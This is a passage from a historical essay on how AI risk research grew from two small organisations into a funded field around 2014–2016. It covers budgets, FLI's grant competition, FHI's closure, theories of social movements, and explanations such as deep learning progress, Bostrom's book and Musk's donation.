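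How much of this money went on AI risk is a matter of judgement. The closest breakdown of the Singularity Institute's work is from early 2011. Yudkowsky's salary of $80,000, the researcher Anna Salamon's $36,000 and about $180,000 a year for the fellows programme made up roughly 60 percent of the $500,000 the staff said they spent. But Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality at the time, and the fellows were also working on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of aliens, so 30 to 70 percent seems fair for the Institute. For FHI, where AI was not yet a core part of the research, 10 to 40 percent is more plausible.

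| | Income used | Low AI share | High AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | $631,794 | 30% = $190,000 | 70% = $442,000 |
| FHI | $286,000 | 10% = $29,000 | 40% = $114,000 |
| Total | $918,000 | $218,000 | $557,000 |

These income figures are imperfect. The Singularity Institute lost $118,803 of its receipts to theft and did not necessarily spend the rest within the year. In 2010, the first year for which ProPublica has figures, it took in $914,898 and spent $644,669. FHI had private donors as well as the School's grant, and its full budget was about $711,000. Subtracting the theft and using FHI's full budget changes the range to between $225,000 and $643,000, which still rounds to $0.2 million to $0.6 million.

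### Growth before and after 2014

The growth rates below use the 2009 range of $218,000 to $557,000 and Farquhar's totals for the later years. Each annual rate is the constant yearly rate that would produce the same overall increase. For 2014 to 2016, for example, it is the square root of (6.56 ÷ 1.75), minus one.

| Period | Spending at the start | Spending at the end | Multiple | Growth per year |
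|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 to 2014 | $0.22–0.56 million | $1.75 million | 3.1–8.0 | 26–52% |
| 2014 to 2016 | $1.75 million | $6.56 million | 3.7 | 94% |

Inflation makes little difference. US consumer prices rose by about 10 percent between 2009 and 2014, which reduces the first multiple to between 2.9 and 7.3. They rose by only 1 to 2 percent over the next two years, so the second multiple is still about 3.7.

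The field was already growing quickly before the third round of attention, but from a tiny base. Annual spending rose by $1.2–1.5 million over the five years to 2014, and then by another $4.8 million over the next two years.

Much of the earlier growth also came from the Singularity Institute and FHI shifting their work towards AI risk. Their combined budget for all work was about $1.3 million in 2009. In 2014 MIRI spent $0.95 million, and FHI's budget was probably still close to the 2013 figure of just over $1 million. The combined budget had therefore grown by only about half, while spending on AI risk had at least tripled. MIRI's total expenses fell from $1,314,099 in 2012 to $702,093 in 2013, after it sold the Singularity Summit and the rationality training moved to a separate charity.

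Musk's $10 million pledge would have funded the entire field for 5.7 years at the 2014 rate of spending, or for between 18 and 46 years at the 2009 rate. Even the $6.7 million that FLI awarded in 2015, which included Open Philanthropy's contribution, would have covered 3.8 years at the 2014 rate.

Almost none of the increase in 2015 came from that money, because most grantees had barely started. MIRI and the companies each accounted for about $700,000 of the increase. MIRI was much more financially secure than the Singularity Institute had been in 2009, when the institute's assets could not have covered a year's costs. At the end of 2014, MIRI had net assets of $2,186,119, more than twice what it had spent that year, and in 2015 it increased its spending by 74 percent.

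FLI's grantees account for $2.3 million of the $4.8 million increase in spending between 2014 and 2016. (This is slightly less than the $2.5 million calculated earlier for all the grantees, because Farquhar's figures omit a few projects.) Companies account for another $1.6 million and MIRI for $0.8 million. Without the grantees and companies, spending would have grown by 23 percent a year, to about $2.65 million in 2016. That rate is slightly below the lowest estimate for the previous five years.

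Just before the Puerto Rico conference, AI risk work was still a very small field. Two organisations did nearly all of it, and no funder was running an open grant competition. Farquhar found no spending before then by the companies that would spend $1.6 million on it in 2016. Most of the capacity that existed in 2016 appeared during or after the third round of attention, though the older organisations may have helped bring it about.

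All of these sums are tiny by current standards. The donations for 2025 in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $566 million, with some double counting, which is more than 300 times Farquhar's total for 2014. Coefficient Giving alone was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

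## Did institutions make the difference?

AI risk work had more people and money in 2014 than before either earlier round of attention. That alone does not show that the extra capacity produced the different outcome. Written out in full, the institutional explanation has four premises:

1. The warnings of 2000, 2009 and 2014–2015 were comparable.
2. Capacity was greater just before the third round than before the other two.
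3. This capacity existed before the attention, and the people in it turned the attention into funded work.
4. Without them, the attention would have faded as it had before.

Staff lists and budgets show that capacity was greater in 2014. But capacity had also grown between 2000 and 2009, from nothing to two small organisations, and no programme followed the AAAI panel. So a rise in capacity, at least one of that size, was not enough by itself to produce a programme.

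### Three different requests

The three warnings asked researchers for very different things. Joy asked scientists to give up whole lines of research. The AAAI panel asked its colleagues to reassure the public and do some work on verification, but they could otherwise carry on as before. FLI's open letter asked for more research on problems that many of the signatories already found interesting, and within days a donor offered to pay for it, so researchers who agreed could apply for grants. Even if the same institutions had existed at all three dates, researchers would probably have received the 2015 request most favourably.

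This damages the institutional explanation less than it appears to, because existing organisations helped write the third message. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* at FHI, where, Sandberg recalls, a study group discussed the drafts and wrote papers on questions that came up. Dewey, another FHI researcher, helped draft the research priorities that went out with the letter. Joy, by contrast, held back his second manuscript because he was dissatisfied with its remedies. A few salaried colleagues with several years to work on the problem might have found better ones.

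However, the hypothesis was that organisations make use of attention when it arrives, whereas FHI's main contribution was to improve the argument during years when few people were paying attention.

### Nanotechnology and AI in the same essay

Joy's essay warned about several technologies at once, so comparing them holds the author, date, readers and proposed remedy constant. No other comparison in this history comes as close to holding the warning constant. Only nanotechnology had a federal programme with money for research on its social effects, and only it gained a community of scholars and two research centres, as the institutional explanation predicts.

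The result looks less favourable given that most of the social research the programme funded did not address Joy's fear of machines that copy themselves. The programme's purpose was to develop nanotechnology, and leading nanotechnologists worked to get the idea of self-copying machines out of the discussion. By analogy, a large AI programme in 2000 with a budget for social research might have produced good studies of privacy and employment but nothing on loss of control.

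Nanotechnology also had a dedicated organisation, the Foresight Institute, but this did not win much support for its founder Eric Drexler's proposal to build tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. Muehlhauser notes that the proposal never attracted much money or scientific interest, and that the federal programme largely left Drexler out. The proposal may simply have been unworkable. But Muehlhauser also noticed that its supporters sought a popular audience before doing much technical work, and that they were dismissive of chemists, the people they most needed to recruit.

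Cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, has a similar history. Its supporters irritated cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living tissue. According to a cryonicist, the cryobiologists changed their professional society's bylaws to keep cryonicists out. Donors have kept both fields going for decades, but with little growth. Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether the quarrels caused the lack of growth. If they did, a dedicated organisation can hurt its own field by annoying researchers in related fields.

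The Singularity Institute ran the same risk. Its Summits and blogs came before most of its technical work, and Open Philanthropy thought its manner had put off some AI researchers. FLI's organisers did almost the opposite in Puerto Rico, where they courted AI researchers and kept journalists out.

### Which came first

In 2014 and 2015, people from the older organisations contributed to most of the steps that turned alarm about AI into a research programme. The book that Musk recommended came from FHI. Tegmark offered his help after visiting MIRI, and Tallinn, who had learned of the problem from MIRI, paid for the conference. Dewey helped run the grant competition, whose grants Open Philanthropy described as the first explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on the subject. Without FLI's competition, Musk would have had to find another intermediary or divide $10 million among institutes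 that could not have spent it quickly.

The main objection is that attention may have led to the institutions, rather than the other way round. OpenAI, the Leverhulme centre and Russell's centre at Berkeley all came after the publicity of 2014. So did CSER's first postdoctoral researchers and most of the company spending.

Sandberg writes that FHI's funding rose substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*. Between 2005 and 2016, about 60 percent of its money came from the Oxford Martin School, 20 percent from the reinsurer Amlin and 20 percent from private donors. The newer money included a €2 million grant from the European Research Council for a project on making decisions under deep uncertainty. Open Philanthropy later became its most important funder.

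James Martin's gift paid for staff at FHI, one of them wrote the book, and the attention it brought led to more money for FHI. This sequence began with an institution, at a time when the press had little interest in AI risk. That is a good answer to the objection for FHI, and a similar answer applies to MIRI. But most of the growth in spending after 2014 was in companies and university departments that had no AI risk programme before AI risk attracted attention.

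FLI was partly a result of the growing attention to AI risk and partly a source of it. It began before Musk's public warnings, but interest was already growing that spring, partly because of an article that Tegmark had co-written.

### A few quick organisers

FLI also shows that an organisation's staff and budget can be a poor guide to its usefulness. It had no paid staff and a tiny budget, but its volunteers held an international conference seven months after their launch event and opened a grant competition a week after a donor promised funding. They had spare time, good contacts and the trust of both AI researchers and people worried about AI.

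Researchers studying other movements have found the same thing. *Soc 924*, an annotated reading list for a University of Wisconsin–Madison sociology course, includes Marshall Ganz's study of two organisations that tried to unionise Californian farm workers between 1959 and 1966. The United Farm Workers succeeded and its better-funded rival failed. Ganz argued that the United Farm Workers succeeded because its leaders were better informed, more motivated and more inventive about strategy, and that resourcefulness can make up for a lack of resources.

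Muehlhauser found an even more striking example in law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to study legal rules. Much of the field's early success was due to one person, Henry Manne, but he depended on donors, as FLI did. He raised the money for a law-school centre, economics courses for law professors and judges, and fellowships for economists who wanted law degrees. By 1990, 40 percent of American federal judges had attended one of his seminars. Of the 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts.

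However, the field already had quick organisers in 2009, so they alone do not explain the difference. Horvitz and Selman, who organised the Asilomar meeting, could bring leading AI researchers together at least as easily as Tegmark could. But their colleagues saw no urgent danger, nobody from the Singularity Institute or FHI was at the meeting to argue with them, and no donor was waiting for a proposal. FLI later brought all of these groups together in one hotel, which took some money and a great deal of persuasion but not a large institution.

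### What theories of movements and fields predict

In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) went further than they had in 1973. They were willing to assume that every society always has enough discontent to support a movement, so organisation and resources decide whether one appears. One of their examples was Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Its beneficiaries joined groups to lobby for it only after the legislation was before Congress, and a body created by the trade union federation AFL-CIO organised them. If AI followed the same pattern, there would have been enough worry about it to support a movement in 2000, 2009 and 2014–2015, and only the means of acting on that worry would have changed.

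*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) covers science and scholarship, where established researchers resist new programmes. It identifies four conditions: resources, contact with recruits, complaints from high-status insiders, and a presentation that appeals to people in the field.

The political scientist John Kingdon developed a theory of timing from a study of the US federal government in the 1980s. Cairney (2018) explains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that, under this theory, major change requires attention to a problem, a workable solution, and policymakers with a motive to adopt it, all at the same time. Attention moves on quickly but solutions take years or decades to mature, so somebody has to prepare the solution in advance. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes a description of Kingdon's successful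 advocates, who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that most of these "windows of opportunity" close before anyone can use them.

The table applies each theory to the three dates.

| Theory | 2000 | 2009 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy and Zald: resources and organisation | No movement, because there was almost nothing to organise it | Slow growth around a few donors | Rapid growth once a large donor had an organisation to work through |
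| Frickel and Gross: status, resources, contact, presentation | Failure: Joy was an outsider to AI and wanted researchers to stop work | No start: respected insiders met but had little to complain about | Success: all four conditions were present |
| Kingdon: problem, solution and motive together | Attention without an acceptable solution | Brief attention and a modest proposal, with nobody keen to pay for it | Attention, a research agenda and a willing donor within two weeks |

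All three theories give roughly the right outcomes, so the outcomes cannot decide between them. The details are more useful.

McCarthy and Zald's account fits Joy's readers, some of whom were worried and had no organisation to turn to. It fits the AAAI panel poorly, because the people best able to do the research were not discontented. McCarthy and Zald called their theory partial and based it mostly on left-wing American movements. *Soc 924* describes some of the hypotheses in their article as clearly wrong and others as quite useful.

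Frickel and Gross's theory explains 2009 better. It also explains an easily missed feature of FLI's competition. In the call for proposals, which Open Philanthropy quoted, FLI wrote that AI research had so far focused on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". This was a polite version of the insider's complaint, and Stuart Russell had the status to make it. But the four conditions were all present only in 2015, so three cases cannot show which of them mattered. Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies by themselves reveal relatively little about the wider forces that shape such movements.

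The order of events in 2014 fits Kingdon's theory poorly. The organisers of the Puerto Rico conference produced their research agenda after public attention had begun, which by Kingdon's reasoning should have been too late. They could do this because much of the content already existed. Computer scientists had worked on verification for decades, and MIRI had been studying systems that modify themselves. Cairney also notes that skilled advocates in small political systems can help to create their own opportunities, whereas those in Washington mostly have to wait for them, and AI risk work was a very small system.

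Applying Kingdon's theory to a private donor stretches it a long way. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) reports complaints that many researchers use his vocabulary without defining or measuring the concepts, and this criticism could also apply to the bottom row of the table.

### Would the attention have faded?

Two earlier rounds of attention had faded, and most such opportunities pass. Muehlhauser's histories include fields that grew because people had prepared before an opportunity arose. In the 1960s, theologians and philosophers began to work full-time on medical ethics, which American doctors had neglected. When government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, these scholars were the recognised experts. Muehlhauser estimated that $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s had probably played a major part in transforming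 the field. Likewise, economists who favoured free markets founded the Mont Pèlerin Society in 1947 and had an alternative ready when high inflation and unemployment discredited the prevailing policies in the 1970s. They also had luck and support from big business.

These cases favour the institutional explanation, but Muehlhauser chose them partly because they resembled AI risk and partly because good sources were available. He studied most of them quickly.

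Some of what happened in 2015 would very likely have happened anyway. Horvitz had planned the One Hundred Year Study before FLI's launch, and it did not depend on MIRI or FHI. Musk also backed OpenAI that December, so he was willing to support more than one organisation. Without the older institutes and FLI, the publicity might still have led to official reports, a few company projects and a large gift to somebody, but it seems much less likely that 37 research teams would have had grants by the summer.

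Nobody can properly test what the same attention would have achieved without the institutions, because the two were not separate. Without FHI there would have been no *Superintelligence*, which brought part of that attention.

Research on the American women's movement better describes what MIRI and FHI did before 2014. *Soc 924* summarises a study in which Verta Taylor interviewed 57 women who had been activists between 1945 and the 1960s. Taylor found that small, committed and rather exclusive groups had kept alive a movement that many historians had treated as dead after women won the vote in 1920, and that the groups' members and ideas linked one upsurge of activism to the next. The parallel is imperfect because AI risk had no earlier mass movement to preserve. But MIRI and FHI were also small and exclusive, and they kept a few people working on the subject through years when they could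 not have used a large donation.

### FHI after 2015: money without hiring

After 2015, FHI had the opposite problem: it received more money than it could use to hire staff. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of £1,620,452, most of it for reserves, so that FHI could make job offers before its other grants came through. Open Philanthropy warned that the benefit of more funding might be much less than proportional. It attributed a substantial part of FHI's most important work to Bostrom, whose research was already funded and who gave junior researchers little guidance.

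Nineteen months later, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures promised FHI up to £13.3 million, the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The full sum was about 13 times FHI's annual spending in early 2017. According to the Oxford Martin School, the donors committed £6 million immediately and set aside more money for recruiting staff.

FHI grew for a while. It started a programme of two-year posts for young researchers, reached about 40 staff and ran out of room for desks. But Sandberg writes that much of the grant went unspent, because the faculty had limited administrative capacity to recruit staff and then stopped hiring. Since some of the money depended on recruitment, part of the £13.3 million may never have reached Oxford.

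The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, with occasional exceptions. Ough reports that staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level by June 2022. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty.

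Former staff say the university gradually made it harder for FHI to operate. It once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Hiring senior people from disciplines other than philosophy was nearly impossible. During the pandemic, a donor offered to expand a COVID-19 forecasting project led by FHI's Jan Kulveit, but the university's rules made the money too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers. Every former staff member who spoke to Ough believed that the freezes and other measures were meant to stifle FHI's work.

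Critics who knew FHI well put more of the blame on its management. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there before leading CSER, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The trivial offences included using the wrong email service, travelling without risk assessments, and leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill for a SIM card that FHI had bought for a visitor and forgotten to cancel. More seriously, FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give FHI more autonomy, which the university resented. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with Oxford.

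In January 2023 Bostrom published a 1996 email in which he had made racist statements, along with an apology. The university suspended him while it investigated, and concluded in August that he did not hold racist views. The affair damaged FHI's reputation, but it came more than two years after the hiring freeze began, so it cannot explain why the grant went unspent. Bostrom says the university told him that the email played no part in the closure and that the university lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

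The two accounts are compatible. The faculty was slow, so FHI's leaders had reason to go around it, and whenever they tried, the faculty had more reason to tighten its control. Sandberg, who mostly blames the bureaucracy, concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and did not reorganise well as it grew. The Global Priorities Institute, a centre in the same faculty with similarly broad interests, outlived FHI. Ough describes it as less eccentric and easier for other academics to understand, so the faculty could evidently tolerate an unusual institute if it behaved more like a philosophy department.

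Measured by money, FHI's capacity in 2019 was near the top of the field. Its place at Oxford had helped it attract senior academics before 2015, but later prevented it from hiring. FLI's grant competition had largely avoided this problem by paying researchers who already had university posts. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, solved it by leaving Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

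## Other explanations for 2015

AI improved sharply between the AAAI panel's meeting and the Puerto Rico conference. In the same period, an Oxford philosopher published a serious book about the danger, famous people endorsed it, and a billionaire decided to pay for research. Any of these developments might explain the new field, in which case MIRI, FHI and FLI may not deserve much credit for it.

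### Progress in AI

Selman told the Puerto Rico audience that opinion had shifted mainly because machine perception had begun to work. He was unusually well placed to judge this because he had co-chaired the AAAI panel and could compare the mood among AI researchers in 2009 and 2015. He was also a working computer scientist and did not work for an organisation that depended on alarm about AI.

According to Selman, researchers had spent decades writing programs for planning, reasoning and search that needed to be given a description of the world. Such a program might plan a robot's route across a room, but only if somebody had already entered the positions of the furniture. Selman said that even Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, drove around "blind". Once machines could recognise objects and speech, engineers could combine this one advance with all the older methods, making many of them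 more useful.

Much of the improvement came from deep learning. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. With five guesses per picture, it missed the right answer 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best team. In December 2013 DeepMind described a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen image and the score, and beat an expert human at three of them. Google bought DeepMind the next month. Selman also listed the commercial interest of Google, Facebook and Baidu, which he said was on a scale unprecedented in the field.

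These results make Joy's hardware-based forecast look better than it did in 2000. Selman noted that the core ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s and had needed far more data and computing power. He took their success as evidence for what he called Moravec's "hardware hypothesis". But Joy's critics could not have seen such results in 2000, and Selman said the advance surprised the field because many researchers had given up on neural networks.

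The pace of AI progress also explains the AAAI panel's views better than institutions do. The panel's members had standing and contacts, but slow progress in their field gave them little reason to worry. A larger Singularity Institute would probably not have changed their minds.

Other people who were worried in 2014 and 2015 also cited recent advances. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to self-driving cars, digital assistants and a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and called these symptoms of an "IT arms race". A Scientific American columnist, in *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?*, recalled decades of disappointment with robots but thought something had changed in the previous three years. Horvitz, Selman's co-chair, later wrote in *AI, People, and Society* that growing exuberance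 about AI had followed "surprising jumps" in the accuracy of pattern recognition.

Selman's slides do not provide a full explanation, however. They are notes for a talk and record his impression of "a good fraction" of AI researchers, without a survey to support it. He mentioned a series of events and called perception the main one, but gave no evidence for ranking it first. He also served on the conference's organising committee. Above all, he was explaining a change of mood, which can happen without anyone funding research. He told the same audience that AI researchers had reached no consensus on what to do.

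Some researchers who joined the new work had not changed their minds very much. In October 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz, both members of the 2009 panel, published *Rise of Concerns About AI* in a magazine for computer scientists. They saw "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence and thought an intelligence explosion ran counter to what computer scientists understood about the limits on algorithms for learning and reasoning. But they wanted research on loss of control even if the risk was very small and far in the future. Dietterich had just won an FLI grant while remaining sceptical.

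Two further points count against progress as a complete explanation. Few of the winning projects in FLI's competition involved deep learning, though small budgets may be part of the reason. Farquhar also estimated, for AI Impacts, that the companies making the most impressive advances spent nothing on AI safety in 2014. If progress alone were enough to produce safety research, these companies should have been among the first to pay for it.

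Progress in AI cannot explain the earlier work on its risks, either. Bostrom started his book in 2009, and MIRI had been writing about the danger since the early 2000s. Both predate the easing of an "AI winter" in the early 2010s, which Ough connects with FHI's growing interest in AI.

### The book and its famous readers

*Superintelligence* made a clearer argument than Joy's essay. Joy wanted to stop developing the technology. Bostrom argued that the danger lay in the machine's goals, which made it a design problem that computer scientists could work on without wanting AI research to stop.

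Even sceptics such as Dietterich and Horvitz had a version of the idea. They imagined telling a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible and having it drive at 125 mph. They called this kind of failure the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" and thought that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence were variations on it. Their remedy was a machine that reasons about what people intend and asks for guidance when it is unsure.

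But Bostrom's argument was not new in 2014. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might dominate people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. The AAAI panel also already knew many of the ideas and was unimpressed.

The effect of *Superintelligence* probably depended more on who had written it and how. Peter McCluskey, an investor who had donated to MIRI in 2009, argued this in *The AI Safety Landscape* (2016). He wrote that the book had little effect on people already interested in the subject but greatly increased the number willing to express concern. He thought it looked academic and neutral enough to cite, whereas similar arguments from Yudkowsky and MIRI had lacked prestige in universities. McCluskey was presuming this and had no data, but it fits the book's reception.

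That prestige came partly from Oxford University, where Bostrom directed an institute and whose press published the book. The same text on a blog would probably have had far fewer academic readers.

Famous readers helped spread the argument. Sam Altman, who had recently taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject. Bill Gates wrote that he agreed with Musk and did not "understand why some people are not concerned". Nate Soares, MIRI's new executive director, quoted Gates in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) and observed that researchers who were not concerned now had to explain themselves. Gates made the remark in late January 2015, after the conference and Musk's donation, so it could not have influenced either.

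Fame alone had not been enough in 2000, when Joy was already very well known. Fame in another field could even be a handicap, since AI researchers in 2009 had disliked warnings from outsiders. Dietterich and Horvitz noted in 2015 that most of the prominent people raising the alarm still came from outside computer science. Stuart Russell's endorsement therefore mattered more to researchers than Hawking's or Gates's, because many researchers had learned AI from Russell's textbook.

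The endorsers also had ties to the institutions. Moss (2014) noted that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were already on CSER's advisory board when they published their warning in May 2014, and the warning named CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI. Their board membership does not show that CSER persuaded them, because new institutes naturally invite sympathetic people to be advisers. Scientific American overstated Tegmark's influence when it described Hawking, Gates and Musk as all responding to his initiative. Musk, at least, was publicly recommending Bostrom's book five months before the Puerto Rico conference.

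For donors, the important change was in what experts were willing to say. Karnofsky recalled in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that his biggest question had been why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. He had guessed that they had strong reasons not to worry but weren't bothering to argue for them. As he got to know AI researchers, saw how they and others received *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from Puerto Rico, he came to believe that no existing academic field had the relevant expertise, and that AI researchers' silence was therefore much weaker evidence than he had assumed.

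Soares had a similar experience at the conference. He had expected to spend it answering objections to the idea that superintelligent machines were dangerous, but found "a rapidly-formed consensus" that there were serious challenges ahead. His account appeared the day before MIRI began a fundraising drive, so he had a reason to be enthusiastic. The account is still compatible with Selman's more cautious report, because people can agree that a problem exists and disagree about the remedy.

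### Musk's decision

Musk provided about 82 percent of the money awarded in FLI's first competition, and Open Philanthropy provided the rest. That share of the grantees' spending in 2016 comes to about $1.9 million, or 40 percent of the rise in the whole field's spending since 2014. If Musk had lost interest in December 2014, most of the 37 teams would probably have had no grant the following summer.

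At the spring 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that he began to worry about AI at university, according to 24.hu's *„Terminátor-fogatókönyvtől” retteg Elon Musk* (2026), a Hungarian report based on AP's coverage. If so, he was already worried in 2000 and 2009 but did not become a major donor to the field. He also had far less money then, and had committed most of it to his companies.

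Musk told the court that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk dated this quarrel to 2015. Commenters on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)*, a collection of messages released during the case, point out that Musk's biographer dated it to 2013. One account places the quarrel at a birthday party, and Musk's birthday is in late June, so in 2015 it would have come more than five months after he pledged the money to FLI, too late to have prompted the pledge.

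Musk also had reasons to present his motives favourably. He was seeking more than $150 billion in damages, and OpenAI's lawyer attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes". The judge remarked that Musk was building a company in exactly the same business despite the risks he described (AP, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026). The verdict did not settle the matter, because the jury found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

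The emails are better evidence because they date from the time. On 25 May 2015, four months after the FLI pledge, Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk thought it was worth discussing, and eventually gave OpenAI at least $38 million, nearly four times his pledge to FLI.

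This sequence suggests that people with proposals strongly influenced how Musk spent his money. FLI offered him a way to fund other people's research, Altman offered him a laboratory, and he paid for both. A worried donor in 2015 could as easily have put the first $10 million into building AI, so FLI and its research agenda affected where the money went even if they did not create the donor's concern.

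Without Musk, the field would probably have found another large donor before long. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 article on philanthropy, put Open Philanthropy's giving on AI risk at about $7.5 million so far, including $5.5 million for Russell's centre at Berkeley. Karnofsky's reasons for changing his mind included the book's reception and the conference, which both preceded Musk's pledge. However, the article suggested that high-profile funding makes people take a subject more seriously, so Musk's money may have made the later grants easier to justify. Without him, the field would most likely have started later and more slowly, with fewer university teams.

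### The same $10 million in 2000 and 2009

A donor persuaded by Joy's essay in 2000 would first have needed someone to run a competition, perhaps the Foresight Institute or the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The applicants would probably have included arms-control specialists, ethicists, and engineers with ideas for safer nanotechnology. Little in the replies to the essay suggests that AI researchers would have applied.

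Spending $10 million on AI might have created a small community working mainly on jobs, privacy and public attitudes, judging by the federal nanotechnology programme. NSF committed a similar sum to social research in that programme, and most of the research did not address Joy's self-copying machines.

Giving the $10 million directly to the new Singularity Institute in 2000 would have been riskier, because the institute still wanted to build a self-improving AI. The money would have paid for programmers to attempt what the institute later warned against. They would almost certainly have failed, but the donation would not have funded AI risk work.

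The prospects were better in 2009, because five members of the AAAI panel later won FLI grants and might have applied for similar grants in 2009. The table below is based on the generous assumptions that all five would have received the same sums as in 2015, and that the Singularity Institute and FHI could each have used extra money equal to their 2009 income or budget for three years.

| Recipient in 2009 | Extra money over three years |
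|---|---|
| Five AAAI panel members | $0.82 million |
| Singularity Institute | $1.90 million |
| FHI | $2.13 million |
| Total | $4.85 million |

Even on these assumptions, more than half of the $10 million would have remained unspent. If the two organisations had divided the extra money between subjects as they divided their existing budgets, only about $1.6–3.0 million would have paid for AI risk work. They might well have spent less, since neither had shown that it could quickly use much more money.

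Other people would have applied. Machine ethicists such as Wallach and Allen were already working on related problems, and ordinary verification researchers could have adapted their proposals. But the reviewers would probably have been people like the panellists, who thought loss of control unlikely, and they might have preferred projects on privacy or software reliability. The donor could also have paid for an inexpensive conference to change their minds, though in 2009 the speakers could not have cited Bostrom's finished book or deep learning's results.

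A gift in 2009 would therefore have been more useful than one in 2000. It might have doubled or tripled spending on AI risk for a few years and given some academics an early start, but it seems unlikely that it could have attracted 300 applications.

### The critics' account

Some scholars think a small, wealthy network made AI safety into a field and shaped its beliefs. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. In their account, these activities reinforce one another. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, choose a career on the community's advice, and later bring its ideas into a technology company.

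Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, connect AI safety with transhumanism, effective altruism and several related ideologies, and trace these to the eugenics tradition. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on their work and argues that the resulting company safety rules leave out harms to Black people. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a related complaint that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what computer scientists can publish.

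The early history, with its transhumanist researchers and handful of rich donors, supports part of this criticism. The emails from Musk's lawsuit contain another example. In June 2015 Altman suggested that five people govern the proposed AI laboratory: himself, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funded Open Philanthropy. This was only a proposal, but it shows how few people Altman had in mind to make decisions that he hoped would benefit everyone.

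Ahmed and colleagues' account has a problem with dates as an explanation of 2015. They trace the community to the early 2000s, but their main example of a large infusion of money is the FTX Future Fund of 2022, which the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried financed. Effective altruist organisations contributed little money to AI risk before 2015, and most of the money in FLI's competition went to universities and academic laboratories outside the network's organisations.

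Other writers give AI researchers more of the credit. *Activism by the AI Community* describes a sustained campaign by researchers through open letters, statements of principles, new centres and advice to governments. Several thousand researchers signed the principles from FLI's 2017 conference at Asilomar. But the two accounts overlap, because FLI organised that conference and wealthy donors supported FLI. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) repeats the criticism that the field excluded outsiders, but dates the field's formation to the mid-2010s, when organisations were starting to use AI in practice. That is closer to Selman's explanation.

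The critics, unlike Selman, are asking whose values the field serves. A network of rich donors could fund worthwhile research on a real danger or useless research on an imaginary one. Even a sympathetic reader could agree that the network had drawbacks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about AI avoided some of academia's problems and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

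The critics' account of the years before 2014 resembles the institutional one. The relevant ideas had no major donor in 2000 and only modest support in 2009. In both accounts, the later growth came from money and organisation, but they differ on whether that growth was good.

### Which explanations fit together

Progress in AI, Bostrom's book and Musk's donation are compatible explanations. Deep learning made the danger seem less remote to AI researchers and gave Musk a reason to worry about Google. The book gave academics an argument to cite, and Russell's support made it easier for computer scientists to take part. MIRI's plans developed in much the same order. In *2015 in review*, Malo (2016) recalls that MIRI decided to expand after noticing more interest in 2014, then considered moving faster because of the response to the book and the conference.

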